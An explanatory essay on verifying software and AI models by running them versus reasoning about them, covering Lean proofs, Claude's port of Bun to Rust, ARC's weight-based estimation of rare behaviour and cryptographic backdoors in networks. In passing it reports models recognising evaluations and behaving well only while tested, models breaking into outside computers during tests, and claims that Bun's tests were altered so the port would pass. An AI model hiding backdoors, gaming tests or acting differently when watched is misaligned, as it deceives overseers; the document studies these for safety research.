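Almost everyone wants a program not to crash, so that part of a specification can be written without knowing the program's purpose. Proving anything more requires a statement of what the program is for.

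In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discuss how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, asked Claude Opus 5.5 to describe one of Anthropic's software packages in the proof language Lean. With a couple of short prompts, he got 16 sets of corrections for real bugs. Tolmach and Klaus think this is an excellent way to find bugs, because it forces the model to state its assumptions. But a proof about such a description holds for the actual code only if the description matches that code. Claude's proofs for the 123 libraries avoid this problem because they deal directly with the machine code, but their specifications may still be wrong. If the same model writes the program and the specification, a single misunderstanding could affect both, much as a faulty design at Intel once matched a faulty specification.

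The test with 21 bugs suggests how much depends on a good specification, because most of the difficulty lay in working out what the code was supposed to do. All 21 were logic bugs, in which software breaks a rule it should follow, often one that nobody wrote down. In one part of the test, Claude Mythos 5 tried to prove informally that the code was correct. It found eight of the bugs when it had to infer the rules from the code, and all 21 when the researchers told it which rule each bug broke. When it reviewed the code without attempting a proof, it found 11 without the rules and 20 with them.

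Even a good specification doesn't cover the software around a program. kirancodes.me, a programmer's blog, describes a compression program with a proof in Lean that decompression always restores the original, for any data smaller than a gigabyte. The blogger had a Claude agent run the program more than 105 million times over a weekend, with tools that detect memory errors. The agent found no memory errors in the program's own code, but it did find two bugs. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026), on jmason.ie, notes that both were outside what the proofs covered. One was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses.

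### Reading, testing and the port of Bun

AI models that look for bugs often both read the code and run it. Anthropic built an agent that reads a Python function and its documentation, writes a property that the function should have, and checks whether the property holds on many generated inputs. The researchers tried it on more than 100 popular packages. In the numerical library NumPy, it found that a function for drawing random numbers from a distribution with only positive values sometimes returned negative ones. Running the function revealed the bug, but the agent reasoned incorrectly about the cause and proposed a wrong fix. The researchers traced the bug to an unstable calculation and fixed it themselves.

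The test with 21 bugs compared such methods. Help Net Security reports that fuzzing with a language model's help found none of the bugs when the model worked without the rules and only one when it had them. This is partly because logic bugs usually produce a wrong result instead of a crash, so a fuzz test may trigger one without detecting it. The researchers also tried symbolic execution, the technique Intel used on its chips, with the rules supplied. Claude found 13 bugs in that trial by reading the code, but the symbolic execution tool confirmed only two.

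These bugs would have been very hard to find by trying many inputs, and reading the code was far more effective. The researchers still relied on runs to check the findings, and one run was enough to confirm a bug. A bug counted only if the submitted input made the old and corrected programs behave differently.

A much larger project shows what people and AI agents do to get a whole program working. Bun runs software written in JavaScript and has more than 22 million downloads a month. Anthropic bought it in December 2025 and uses it in Claude Code. In May 2026 Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, had Claude translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust. He used an early version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the work.

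Sumner's main reason for rewriting Bun in Rust was that testing hadn't caught enough errors. In Zig, programmers must make sure that a program releases each piece of memory exactly once, and mistakes in doing this had caused many crashes and leaks in Bun. According to his July 2026 account (Bun, 2026), his team already ran its tests on every change with a tool that detects memory errors, and fuzzed the program around the clock. Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes before the program runs, so one purpose of the rewrite was to replace some runs with automatic reasoning about the code. For some kinds of memory error, the compiler's check is sound but incomplete, meaning that it also rejects some correct code, so programmers can mark code "unsafe" to switch off part of the checking. The new version of Bun has about 27,000 lines of unsafe code, or 4% of the total.

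During the translation, the agents worked almost entirely by reading. Sumner ran up to 64 copies of Claude at once and forbade them to compile the code because compiling took too long. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that they translated all 535,496 lines in about two days, and that two other agents checked each change for mistakes before it was accepted. None of the resulting code compiled, and Claude then spent about 12 hours fixing some 1,600 compiler errors. Compiling doesn't run a program, so careful reading could have caught these mistakes, but two rounds of review had missed them. According to kiriz's reading of the project's history in *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN*, a background process was soon compiling the code repeatedly, and the agents worked from a shared list of errors.

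After that, the project depended on running tests. Bun has a test suite with about a million assertions, which are statements about what the program should do in particular cases. Because the tests don't depend on the language Bun is written in, they could check the new version as well as the old one. Willison (2026) quotes Sumner as saying that he hadn't expected the translation to work, and that he decided to adopt it only after a high percentage of the tests began to pass. Sumner read the agents' reports and looked for problems, but no person could have reviewed more than a million new lines in the 11 days the project took. He estimated that the same work would have taken three engineers about a year.

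According to *Bun завершил перенос с Zig на Rust* (2026), a report on a Russian Linux site, every test passed on six platforms before the team adopted the Rust code, and nobody had deleted or skipped any. Critics cited in Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* objected that some tests had been changed so that the Rust version would pass. They also pointed to new bugs, and the team later acknowledged and fixed 19 faults that the old version didn't have. The team also did 11 rounds of security review and began to fuzz the parts of Bun that read files and other input.

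The project reflects Sumner's choices as well as the AI agents' preferences, because he decided when they could compile and when they had to test. Tests were the obvious choice, since they already existed and each run took little compute. A proof would have needed a specification, and Bun had none apart from its tests and the old code. Nobody wanted to prove that the new version always does the same as the old one, because the new version fixes 128 of the old one's bugs and such a proof would have meant that they were all still there.

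## Estimating a neural network's behaviour from its weights, 2022 to 2026

Bun's tests checked for mistakes that turn up in ordinary use. Testers of a large AI model also have to worry about behaviour that hardly ever occurs. If a model does something harmful in one conversation out of a million, a thousand test conversations have about a 0.1% chance of revealing it, and even 3 million would miss it 5% of the time. A service that handles a billion conversations a day would produce about a thousand harmful ones.

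The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety organisation, hopes to answer such questions by calculating from a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Testers can't produce some of the inputs that matter. For example, ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) considers a model that misbehaves when it encounters the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. Testers couldn't show the model those factors, but somebody might one day.

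A capable model may also notice that it is in a test and behave well until the test is over. Christiano (2026) writes in his essay *Returning to ARC* that AI systems are already fully aware when someone is evaluating them.

Test runs can also cause harm. In 2026 AI models broke into the computers of outside companies during tests, and a commenter on Christiano's essay complained that developers had failed to notice for weeks. Testers can cut a model off from the internet, but the barrier can fail, and isolation makes the test less like real use. Estimating a model's behaviour from its weights avoids the risk of a break-in, as long as the calculation doesn't amount to running the model.

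### Three one-in-a-million conditions

ARC illustrates the possible saving in runs with a program that labels a model's output as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold. Each condition holds for one random input in a million. If the three are independent, they all hold for one input in 10¹⁸, so it would take about 10¹⁸ runs to see one case. Somebody who knows the three conditions can estimate each probability separately with about a million runs, then multiply the results. This takes about 3 million runs, but the estimate will be rough because each condition will hold in only about one of its million runs.

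This shortcut works only if the three conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. Anyone using the shortcut therefore has to show from how the model works that the conditions are independent.

Another way to save runs is importance sampling. The tester runs the model on inputs chosen to make the rare event more likely, then corrects for that choice by weighting the results. If an input normally has probability *p* and the tester picks it with probability *q*, an occurrence of the event on that input counts as *p*/*q* of an occurrence. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* (2024) compared this with other methods for estimating how often small language models of one, two and four layers would choose a particular next token. The true frequencies were between one in 100,000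 and one in a billion, and there was only enough computing for about 65,000 runs. Two kinds of importance sampling did best. Two methods that fitted a distribution to the model's internal numbers and extrapolated from it did worse, and they also needed sample runs.

Importance sampling fails if nobody can find an input that triggers the event. ARC gives the example of a model that prints its input's SHA-256 hash, a thoroughly scrambled string of 256 bits. Finding an input with a chosen hash is infeasible. But if the bits behave like fair coin tosses, the chance of getting that hash is about 1 in 2²⁵⁶, and calculating this doesn't require running the model.

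### The matching sampling principle

In 2025 ARC gave its programme a target, which it calls the matching sampling principle. Let *M* be a type of program, such as a neural network of a certain shape, and let θ be the numbers that complete it, such as the weights. The program takes two inputs, *c* and *x*, and the question is what it outputs on average over random *x* for a given *c*. The principle claims that each *M* has an estimator *G*, and each θ has an explanation π no longer than a fixed multiple of θ's own length, such that for every ε above 0:

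1. *G* takes at most a fixed multiple of *T*/ε² steps, where *T* is the time for one run of the program.
2. The squared error of *G*, averaged over random *c*, is at most ε² times the variance of the program's output over *x*, also averaged over *c*.
3. *G* is "mechanistic".

The first two conditions describe what sampling achieves with 1/ε² runs. If ε is 1%, *G* gets about as much time as 10,000 runs would take and must be about as accurate as sampling with that many runs. The input *c* stops π from simply stating the answer, because the explanation must be ready before anyone picks *c*, and there are normally far too many values of *c* to list an answer for each.

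Sampling satisfies the first two conditions, so the principle would be trivial without the third. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but loosely it means that the estimator must deduce the average from the program's structure. Suppose an estimator runs a program on 100 of its 2^*n* inputs and gets 1 every time, while everything known about the program's structure suggests an average of 0. Sampling would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator can count only the 100 cases it has checked, so its estimate would be 100/2^*n*.

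Mike Winer, a researcher at ARC, describes the rule as never assuming that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. He applies it to every part of a network as well as to the whole. The rule is hard to define precisely because ARC wants to exclude a kind of inference, and the same inference can take many forms in code. A ban on running the network would be precise but too strict, because Winer allows an estimator to run it, even on randomly chosen inputs, provided it doesn't generalise from the results. A ban on generalising from the network's outputs would be too weak, because an estimator could instead sample some complicated object built from the network.

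A mechanistic estimator may still need to run the program, sometimes many times. ARC describes a program that takes 100 input bits, of which only the first 10 affect the output. It outputs 1 for 49% of the 1,024 combinations of those 10 bits, by chance. An explanation of the program can include the fact that the other 90 bits don't matter, but there is no reason for the 49%, so the estimator has to run all 1,024 combinations to find the exact figure. If there is time for only 512 runs, it checks 512 combinations and assumes that half of the rest give 1. Its typical error is then about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for random sampling with the same number of runs. ARC expects much larger gains for trained networks, which have more structure.

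In the most general case, *M* is a universal Turing machine, which can run any program. θ is then the text of a program, and ARC forces the program to halt after a million steps, so the halting problem doesn't arise. According to the principle, a single estimator could match sampling on every such program if it had the right explanation. Solving this case would solve all the others, because a program can implement any network. ARC also considers a version it calls "arguably bold", in which the estimator gets a random program without an explanation and has to come closer to the right average the longer it works. The estimator would presumably have to search for the structure itself.

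Even the general case would not support everything rhollerith claimed. If a program ignores *x*, it has one output for each *c*, so the variance is 0 and the estimator must be exactly right. But the estimator is also allowed enough time to run the program, so for questions about a single run, the principle does not imply any saving over running it.

### Following all inputs at once

ARC's main method for making such estimates is cumulant propagation, which it introduced in 2022. Like Intel's symbolic simulation, it goes through a program's steps without picking a particular input, but it describes the possible inputs only approximately.

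The simplest version tracks only averages. Suppose a circuit checks whether *x*₁ and *x*₂ are both 1, checks whether *x*₂ and *x*₃ are both 1, and outputs 1 if both checks pass. If each bit is a fair coin toss, each check passes with probability 1/4, and multiplying as if the checks were independent gives 1/16. The true answer is 1/8, because both checks share *x*₂ and the circuit outputs 1 whenever all three bits are 1. Getting this right requires tracking how the two checks vary together.

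Cumulants are numbers that describe the distribution of a set of quantities in increasing detail. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances (a covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together). Cumulants of third and higher order are all 0 for a normal distribution, or bell curve, so they measure how far the quantities depart from one.

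ARC has applied the method to multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of neural network. Each layer forms weighted sums of the numbers from the layer before and passes each sum through a fixed function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with 0. Here is a tiny network with two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Its first layer computes *a* = *x*₁ and *b* = 0.6*x*₁ + 0.8*x*₂ and applies ReLU to each. Its second layer subtracts the second result from the first and applies ReLU again. To estimate the average output:

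1. Both *a* and *b* have mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is 0.6. These values are exact.
2. ReLU turns each into a quantity with mean 1/√(2π), or about 0.399, and variance 0.341. ReLU passes on changes in its input only when the input is positive, which is half the time, so the covariance falls to roughly 0.6 × ½ × ½ = 0.15. (The exact value is 0.18.)
3. The difference has mean 0 and variance 0.341 + 0.341 − 2 × 0.15 = 0.382.
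4. If the difference had a normal distribution, its average after ReLU would be 0.399 × √0.382, or about 0.25.

The true average is 0.18. If we ignored the covariance, step 3 would give a variance of 0.682 and the final estimate would be 0.33, so including the covariance removes about half of the error. Most of the remaining error comes from step 4, because the difference isn't normally distributed. It is exactly 0 whenever *a* and *b* are both negative, which happens about 35% of the time. Third-order and higher cumulants describe such departures from normality. These departures matter less in a wide network, where each sum has hundreds of terms, because the sum of many weakly related terms is usually close to normal.

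### Faster than sampling, for random networks

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that uses a particular network's weights to estimate its average output over random inputs, without running the network on any of them. The estimates are accurate for networks whose weights are random, as they are before training.

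Let *n* be the width, the number of values in each layer. For a fixed number of layers, one run takes about *n*² steps, so sampling with 1/ε² runs takes about *n*²/ε² steps and gives a squared error of order ε². Wu and colleagues proved that their best algorithm gets a squared error of the same order in about *n*/ε² steps, which is *n* times fewer. The proof applies on average over random weights, requires ε to be no larger than about 1/*n*, and assumes that the fixed function in each layer is a polynomial, which ReLU is not.

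They tested the algorithm on ReLU networks anyway. With width 256 and four hidden layers (the layers between input and output), it beat sampling across amounts of computation that varied by a factor of about 10 million. In some cases it matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the computation. With two hidden layers the advantage was around a thousandfold. To confirm that the algorithm could estimate the averages without running the networks, the researchers had to learn the true averages by running each network about 17 billion times.

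A cumulant in which the same neuron appears more than once is much larger than one that involves only different neurons, so the method gives the repeated cases special treatment. When the researchers left this out, the error no longer shrank as the networks became wider, and the method lost its advantage over sampling.

The results on rare events are more relevant to safety. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a function that gives 1 if its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output was the probability of a rare event. Their algorithm used about as much computation as running the network 5,695 times. Sampling with that many runs is less accurate than always guessing 0 once the probability drops below 1 in 5,695. The algorithm's typical error was under 30% for probabilities a hundred times lower than that, about 1 in 570,000, and it beat every rival method until the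 probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower.

They also used such estimates to train a small network to imitate another, without running either on sample inputs. This worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. ARC hopes such training could one day make a model avoid a dangerous event that never occurred in any run.

These networks are all very different from the ones people use. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) acknowledges that the algorithms often run slower than sampling even when they need fewer arithmetic operations, because nobody has seriously optimised them for the hardware. Depth is a more basic problem. Wu and colleagues conjecture that if the method tracks cumulants up to order *K* in a network with *L* hidden layers of width *n*, its squared error is at most a constant times (*L*/*n*)^*K*. This bound grows with depth, whereas sampling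 doesn't get less accurate in deeper networks. With eight hidden layers of width 256, the version that tracked fourth-order cumulants already did worse than sampling.

Training makes estimation harder still. In a random network, the low-order cumulants contain most of the information, but training can make particular high-order ones important, and the algorithm cannot identify which. ARC suspects that the algorithm will need "advice" that identifies them and changes with every step of training.

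### A contest open to both methods

In May 2026, ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd opened the White-Box Estimation Challenge, in which contestants estimate the average outputs of random networks with limited computation. They may read the weights, run the network, or both. In its announcement, ARC admitted that its own methods break down as networks get deeper, but said it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

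The first main phase used networks 256 wide and 32 layers deep. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods tended to be variations of sampling. For the second phase, which closed to submissions on 17 October 2026, the organisers made the networks four times as wide and half as deep to give cumulant propagation a better chance.

*A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey of the published entries, suggests some reasons why sampling did so well. Estimates from means and covariances alone had about 40 times the squared error of plain sampling. With ARC's own code, adding third-order cumulants had made the estimates 46 times better at four layers but only 1.3 times better at 32. The fourth-order version ran out of memory on a machine with 122 gigabytes. The survey can't explain the best scores, because the contestants who achieved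 them published nothing about their methods.

The successful sampling methods also used the weights. One team began with a calculation that took little compute and sorted the neurons into almost always off, almost always on, and uncertain. This calculation handled many of the clear cases, and the team ran the network to resolve the uncertain ones. Other contestants worked out the first layer exactly, or replaced random inputs with a carefully constructed set. Combining reasoning with runs has been the most useful approach so far, at least for deep networks.

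This counts against ARC's current algorithm but doesn't refute the matching sampling principle, which requires only that some mechanistic estimator do as well as sampling. Since nobody has defined "mechanistic", it is hard to say what result would count against the principle.

### Does every surprise have an explanation?

Christiano describes ARC's programme as two bets. One is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The other is that explaining a network's behaviour isn't much harder than training the network to produce it, which he thinks is less than 50% likely. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete.

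His evidence for the first bet comes from mathematics and physics, where people have eventually understood nearly every surprising result of a computation. The mathematician Timothy Gowers calls this the no-coincidence principle. ARC proposed a precise version for circuits in 2025. It concerns circuits that scramble 3*n* bits, never give two inputs the same output, and never turn an input ending in *n* zeros into an output ending in *n* zeros. For *n* = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and a random scrambling would give about a thousand of them outputs that also end in ten zeros. The chance that it would give none of them such an output is about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵, so a circuit with this property almost certainly has it for a reason.

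The conjecture is that there is a fast checker for such reasons. The checker must accept at least one fairly short explanation for every circuit with the property, and it must reject every explanation for 99% of random circuits. The checker can be wrong about a few circuits, so the explanation doesn't have to be a proof.

If ARC is right, its methods would apply to many of the cases rhollerith discusses. Wu and colleagues point out that one could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another by reasoning about the rules and the networks' strengths, without having them play. ARC expects the explanation behind such an estimate to be as large as the network and perhaps just as incomprehensible, but people would not need to understand it because an algorithm would read it.

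So far, this is a hope. Christiano notes that if he gives randomly generated maths problems to OpenAI's GPT-5.6, he can find out how often it succeeds only by running it and counting. ARC can't yet fully explain even the simplest trained networks, such as those in AlgZoo, a collection of tiny networks trained on simple tasks. One commenter replied that his tool had calculated the accuracy of a 432-parameter AlgZoo network from its weights, but he has kept the code private.

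David Matolcsi, a researcher who had contributed to ARC's theoretical work, published a series of posts in 2025 about the obstacles it faces in finding explanations, noticing when a model does well for the wrong reasons, and estimating low probabilities. Winer replies that most of the work on matching sampling came after the posts, and that the results on rare events in random networks are real progress on estimating low probabilities. On finding explanations, he concedes that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to identify structure in a network and use it. He also says he can't explain how noticing wrong reasons would work, and doubts that anyone else at ARC can.

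Another difficulty is that reasoning about a chatbot's weights cannot show how often people ask it for help with homework, so somebody has to observe its users. Winer therefore proposes to learn about the world from samples and about the model by reasoning. He argues that training may have shaped a model to look good to its testers, while nobody has shaped the rest of the world to fool them. This approach is sensible, but an estimate of how a model will behave in use can then be only as good as the samples of the inputs it will receive.

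Another commenter on Christiano's essay dismissed the programme as "a bet on P=NP". Christiano answered that the plan might well fail, but that this had little to do with P and NP. There is some connection, because if P equalled NP, a computer could quickly find any explanation that it could quickly check. But ARC doesn't need to explain arbitrary programs. It wants to build up the explanation of a network while the network trains, in about the time that training takes.

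### Backdoors that nobody can detect

The need to watch a network's training is clearer when somebody has tampered with the network. In 2022 the cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved, under certain cryptographic assumptions, that a company training a network for a customer can hide a backdoor the customer can't detect.

One of their constructions works for any network that sorts inputs into classes, such as loan applications to approve or reject. It uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The company adds a component that checks whether some inconspicuous details of an input form a valid signature for the rest, and changes the network's answer if they do. With the key, the company can get any application approved by altering it slightly. Without the key, the customer cannot feasibly find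 even one input whose answer the component changes, however many runs they make. Someone who studied the network's insides could still notice the signature check.

A second construction hides the backdoor even from people who have all the weights and the training data. It works for a simpler kind of network, whose first layer is made of random numbers that training doesn't change. The company chooses numbers that look random but have a secret pattern, and does everything else honestly. If a certain problem about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) is hard enough, no efficient method can distinguish these numbers from truly random ones.

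Nobody has proved either assumption, and a proof of either would also show that P and NP are different. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis doesn't by itself break these backdoors, because they require only that no attack runs in polynomial time, and the new algorithms for 3-SAT are much slower than that.

If the assumptions hold, any efficient estimator that only reads weights must give practically the same results for a tampered network of the second kind as for an untampered one, because any consistent difference would reveal the backdoor. Its estimates of average behaviour could still be accurate, since ordinary inputs almost never trigger the backdoor, but nobody could use it to find out whether a network has one. Running the network wouldn't reveal the backdoor either, so these backdoors give jacob_cannell no advantage over rhollerith.

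The matching sampling principle is compatible with all this, because it requires only that a good explanation exists, not that anyone can find it, and the explanation could contain the company's secret. Winer accepts that analysing the finished weights of a deliberately obfuscated network is hopeless in the worst case. ARC therefore proposes following the training from the start and recording each piece of structure as it appears. In the second construction, an observer who saw how the company picked its "random" numbers would know about the secret pattern.

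An AI company could do this with its own models, and a superintelligence could do it with programs it designed or trained. But rhollerith also applied his claim to programs that a superintelligence comes across, and someone who downloads a finished network can't watch it being trained.

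## Whether research, chip design and forecasting still depend on runs

Designers of chips, rockets and large AI models still rely on runs, and none of them yet uses ARC's methods instead. In 2010 jacob_cannell argued that this reliance would hold back even a superintelligence. In another LessWrong thread he wrote that progress in processors was already "simulation bound", because engineers design each generation of chips using simulations that run on the previous one. A cleverer designer would still have to wait for those simulations.

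He was thinking partly of his own job as a software engineer, in which he spent 30 to 50% of his day waiting for computers, for example to compile his code. If a project is 60% thinking and 40% waiting, and the thinking took no time, the project would still take 40% as long, a speedup of only 2.5 times. He expected very fast AIs to turn to novels, mathematics and theoretical physics, where they would have less to wait for.

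Another commenter replied that a better algorithm can make a billion tests unnecessary, citing the chess program Deep Fritz, which played at world-champion level while examining far fewer positions per second than the earlier Deep Blue. If a better method needed a tenth of the runs, the waiting in the example above would shrink from 40% to 4% of the original time, and the project would finish 25 times sooner. So jacob_cannell's conclusion holds only if smarter designers need about as many runs as we do.

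He thought they would, because known algorithms were already close to their limits, and he guessed that an AI might double its own speed by rewriting its software. That guess was far too low. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate that between 2019 and 2026 better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700. But they note that algorithmic progress has depended on growing amounts of computing, so these gains don't show that researchers could have done without experiments.

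### Chips that fail the first time

Before a chip goes to the factory, engineers check the design by simulation, formal verification, and emulation, in which special hardware imitates the chip much faster than an ordinary computer can. Siemens EDA, which sells tools for this work, surveys the industry every two years. In its *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), 604 participants reported that checking takes roughly half of a project's time, and most of their projects were behind schedule.

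All this checking is rarely enough. The company's announcement of the results, *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), puts the share of chip projects whose first manufactured chips were good enough at 5%, down from 14.4% in 2024. The others had to correct the design and manufacture it again. Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* gives a historical figure of around 30%, although the survey changed how it recruits participants in 2024, which makes older figures hard to compare. The 5% is also a small number of projects, since only 320 of the participants worked on chips of this kind. (The rest worked on chips whose circuits can be reprogrammed after manufacture.)

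The survey doesn't establish why success has become so rare. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) suggests that the hardest failures now come from interactions between hardware, software, power supply and safety features. A product may fail under real operating conditions even if every block of the chip is correct, every formal property passes and the software starts up in emulation. Intel's Core i7 engineers had a similar problem on a smaller scale when two parts of the chip followed the agreed rules but the rules were wrong.

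If anything, jacob_cannell's claim understated how much chip designers depend on runs today. They rely on simulations and then, nearly always, on what they learn from the first physical chips. But the failures got past both simulation and proof, so they aren't a reason to prefer either method. They are also little evidence about how a designer who could keep the whole system in mind at once would do, because many of these interactions are between parts that were checked separately by different teams.

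The use of proof in chip design has grown slowly. An older survey post from Siemens EDA reports that the use of formal property checking had grown by 4.2% a year since 2012, and that it was much more common on designs with more than 10 million logic gates. AI has spread faster. According to Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026), 82.8% of participants use it beyond trials, though only 9.0% say it is broadly integrated into their checking. Engineers mainly use it to trace the causes of failures, write tests and analyse what the tests have covered, all of which make runs more useful but do not replace them.

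### More thinking with the same computers

In AI research, jacob_cannell's argument has become the compute-bottleneck objection to an intelligence explosion. According to this objection, researchers have to run experiments to find out what works, and experiments take computing power. A million AI researchers could make better use of the available computers, but only up to a point. Progress would then slow down, because researchers would find the easy ideas first and need more experiments to find later ones.

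How much this matters depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between thinking and computing. In this example, a laboratory has one unit of each, weighted equally in Whitfill and Wu's formula, and its rate of progress is set at 1. If σ is ½, a hundred times as much thinking raises the rate to 1.98, and no amount of thinking can raise it to 2. If σ is 2, a hundred times as much thinking raises the rate to about 30. Without computers, progress stops if σ is ½, but if σ is 2, the hundred units of thinking still produce a rate of 25.

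One can estimate σ from how companies respond to prices. If computing becomes half as expensive relative to wages, a company with σ at ½ will use about 41% more computing per employee, while one with σ at 2 will use four times as much. Whitfill and Wu's first estimate, 2.58, means nearly six times as much. For their second estimate, which was near zero, they counted large experiments instead of raw computing. The estimates differ because computing became cheaper relative to wages, but models grew so fast that each large experiment became more expensive. Companies spent a growing share of their budgets on computing throughout. This looks like substitution of computing for labor if they were buying raw computing at a falling price, but like necessity if they were buying large experiments at a rising one.

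Whitfill and Wu have better data for the first model, but they point out that if it were right, adding the size of training runs to the calculation should not have changed the estimate, and it did. The choice of model matters because if σ is below 1 and the amount of computing is fixed, their equations allow an intelligence explosion only if each improvement makes later ones so much easier that a constant staff of human researchers would eventually cause one too. They find that implausible.

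Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), examines what happens if AI research resembles the rest of the economy. One estimate for American manufacturing puts σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, at 0.7. If compute and research labor are weighted equally, this would mean that an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could make AI software improve only about six times faster than today. Other published estimates give maximum speeds between 2 and 100 times today's.

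Davidson doubts that these figures would apply to an intelligence explosion, which would change the ratio of workers to machines by many orders of magnitude. The figures come from industries where that ratio varied by a factor of about two. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. In a survey he cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times faster if all of a company's researchers were as good as its best one. Over longer periods, estimates of σ are closer to 1, perhaps because companies need time to reorganise their work around whatever has become plentiful. Fast-thinking AIs might reorganise in days or weeks.

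Davidson also points out that research needs experiments, and that when algorithms become twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many of them on models of a given ability. Over the past decade, the number of experiments the world could run near the size of the largest models fell sharply, yet Davidson sees no sign that algorithmic progress slowed as a result. This weighs against the objection that only experiments of that size count.

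Davidson concludes that σ is probably between about 0.83 and 1. If so, computing would hardly hold progress back until the amount of thinking had grown about 100,000-fold. This supports a fast intelligence explosion but not rhollerith's view, because for any σ up to 1 the formula gives no progress without experiments. Davidson warns against trusting the formula that far outside the range of the data. He thinks cleverer researchers would need fewer, smaller and better-designed runs.

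He gives a toy example in which thinking replaces computing entirely. With unlimited AIs, each could do some of a neural network's arithmetic in its head, and together they would work out the result of an experiment. This would still be a run, since the AIs would be carrying out the network's steps. They would also use far more computing than the network does, because AIs run on computers too.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, describe how the savings might happen. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. AI researchers could find mistakes in an experiment before starting it, watch it constantly, and stop it as soon as the result was clear. Training runs could also become shorter. If the first took two months and each later one took three quarters as long as the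 one before, any number of them would fit into eight months. Some of each efficiency gain would then have to go toward faster training instead of more capable models.

Eth and Davidson also mention the more radical possibility that if computing power stayed scarce while thinking became abundant, the field might give up training altogether and design AI systems explicitly, as programmers did in the early decades of AI. rhollerith expected superintelligences to build things in roughly this way. The field has moved in the opposite direction for several decades, but Eth and Davidson suspect that this was because computing power grew much faster than the number of researchers.

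Cunningham and colleagues estimate that, since coding agents appeared, each one-point gain on an index of AI capabilities has made AI research about 9% more productive. They calculate that this figure would have to exceed 15% for progress to keep accelerating by itself. They call the figures rough and think the effect has been getting stronger.

### Guessing the results of experiments

If AI could predict which experiments will succeed, researchers could skip many that would fail. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, using pairs of ideas from published papers, such as two ways of tricking a chatbot into breaking its rules. The task was to predict which idea did better on most of the benchmarks. Their system combined OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which they trained further on 6,000 earlier pairs, with a program that looked up related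 papers.

On 45 pairs about language processing, the system was right 64.4% of the time. Groups of five experts, deciding by majority vote, were right 48.9% of the time, slightly worse than tossing a coin. That is 29 correct answers against 22, so much of the difference could be due to chance. Picking the best expert on each topic afterwards raises the experts' score to 60%. On the full test of 1,585 pairs, which the experts didn't attempt, the system was right 77% of the time. It also scored 63.6% on ideas from unpublished projects, whose results it couldn't have read.

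Without the extra training, the leading models of the time did no better than guessing. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, found a similar result with a far smaller model. After training on past results, it chose the better idea 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without such training. In both studies, the models learned from the results of thousands of experiments that other people had run, much as the Code World Model learned from recordings of running programs.

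Predicting how well an idea will work is harder than choosing between two ideas. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked five recent models to make such predictions. They took working solutions to eight machine-learning problems from past competitions and had AI models propose 288 changes, half meant to improve the score and half to make it worse. The five models then read the code and each proposed change and predicted the new score before anyone trained anything.

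Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the five models, correctly predicted 82% of the time whether the score would rise or fall. Its predictions had an R² of 0.49, meaning that the actual results accounted for about half of the variation in its predictions. R² was 0.94 on one task and 0.39 on another. Under a simple statistical model, a researcher who ran only the idea that Opus ranked first would get about 70% of the gain from the best idea available. All five models underestimated large changes, and more reasoning helped only the three strongest. Bansal and colleagues conclude that such predictions can help to decide which experiments to run but cannot yet replace them.

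These were small problems of a familiar kind, so the results may overstate the models' ability. More information doesn't always help. In *rTaste* (2026), AI agents proposed small experiments and predicted whether each would succeed. Their own reading and searching gave them no measurable advantage over a model that had read only the original paper and the experimental plans.

At present, predictions are most useful when combined with runs. *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that predicts which of its candidate programs are worth trying and then runs those. The agent reached its final results six times faster than agents that ran everything, and the results were 6% better.

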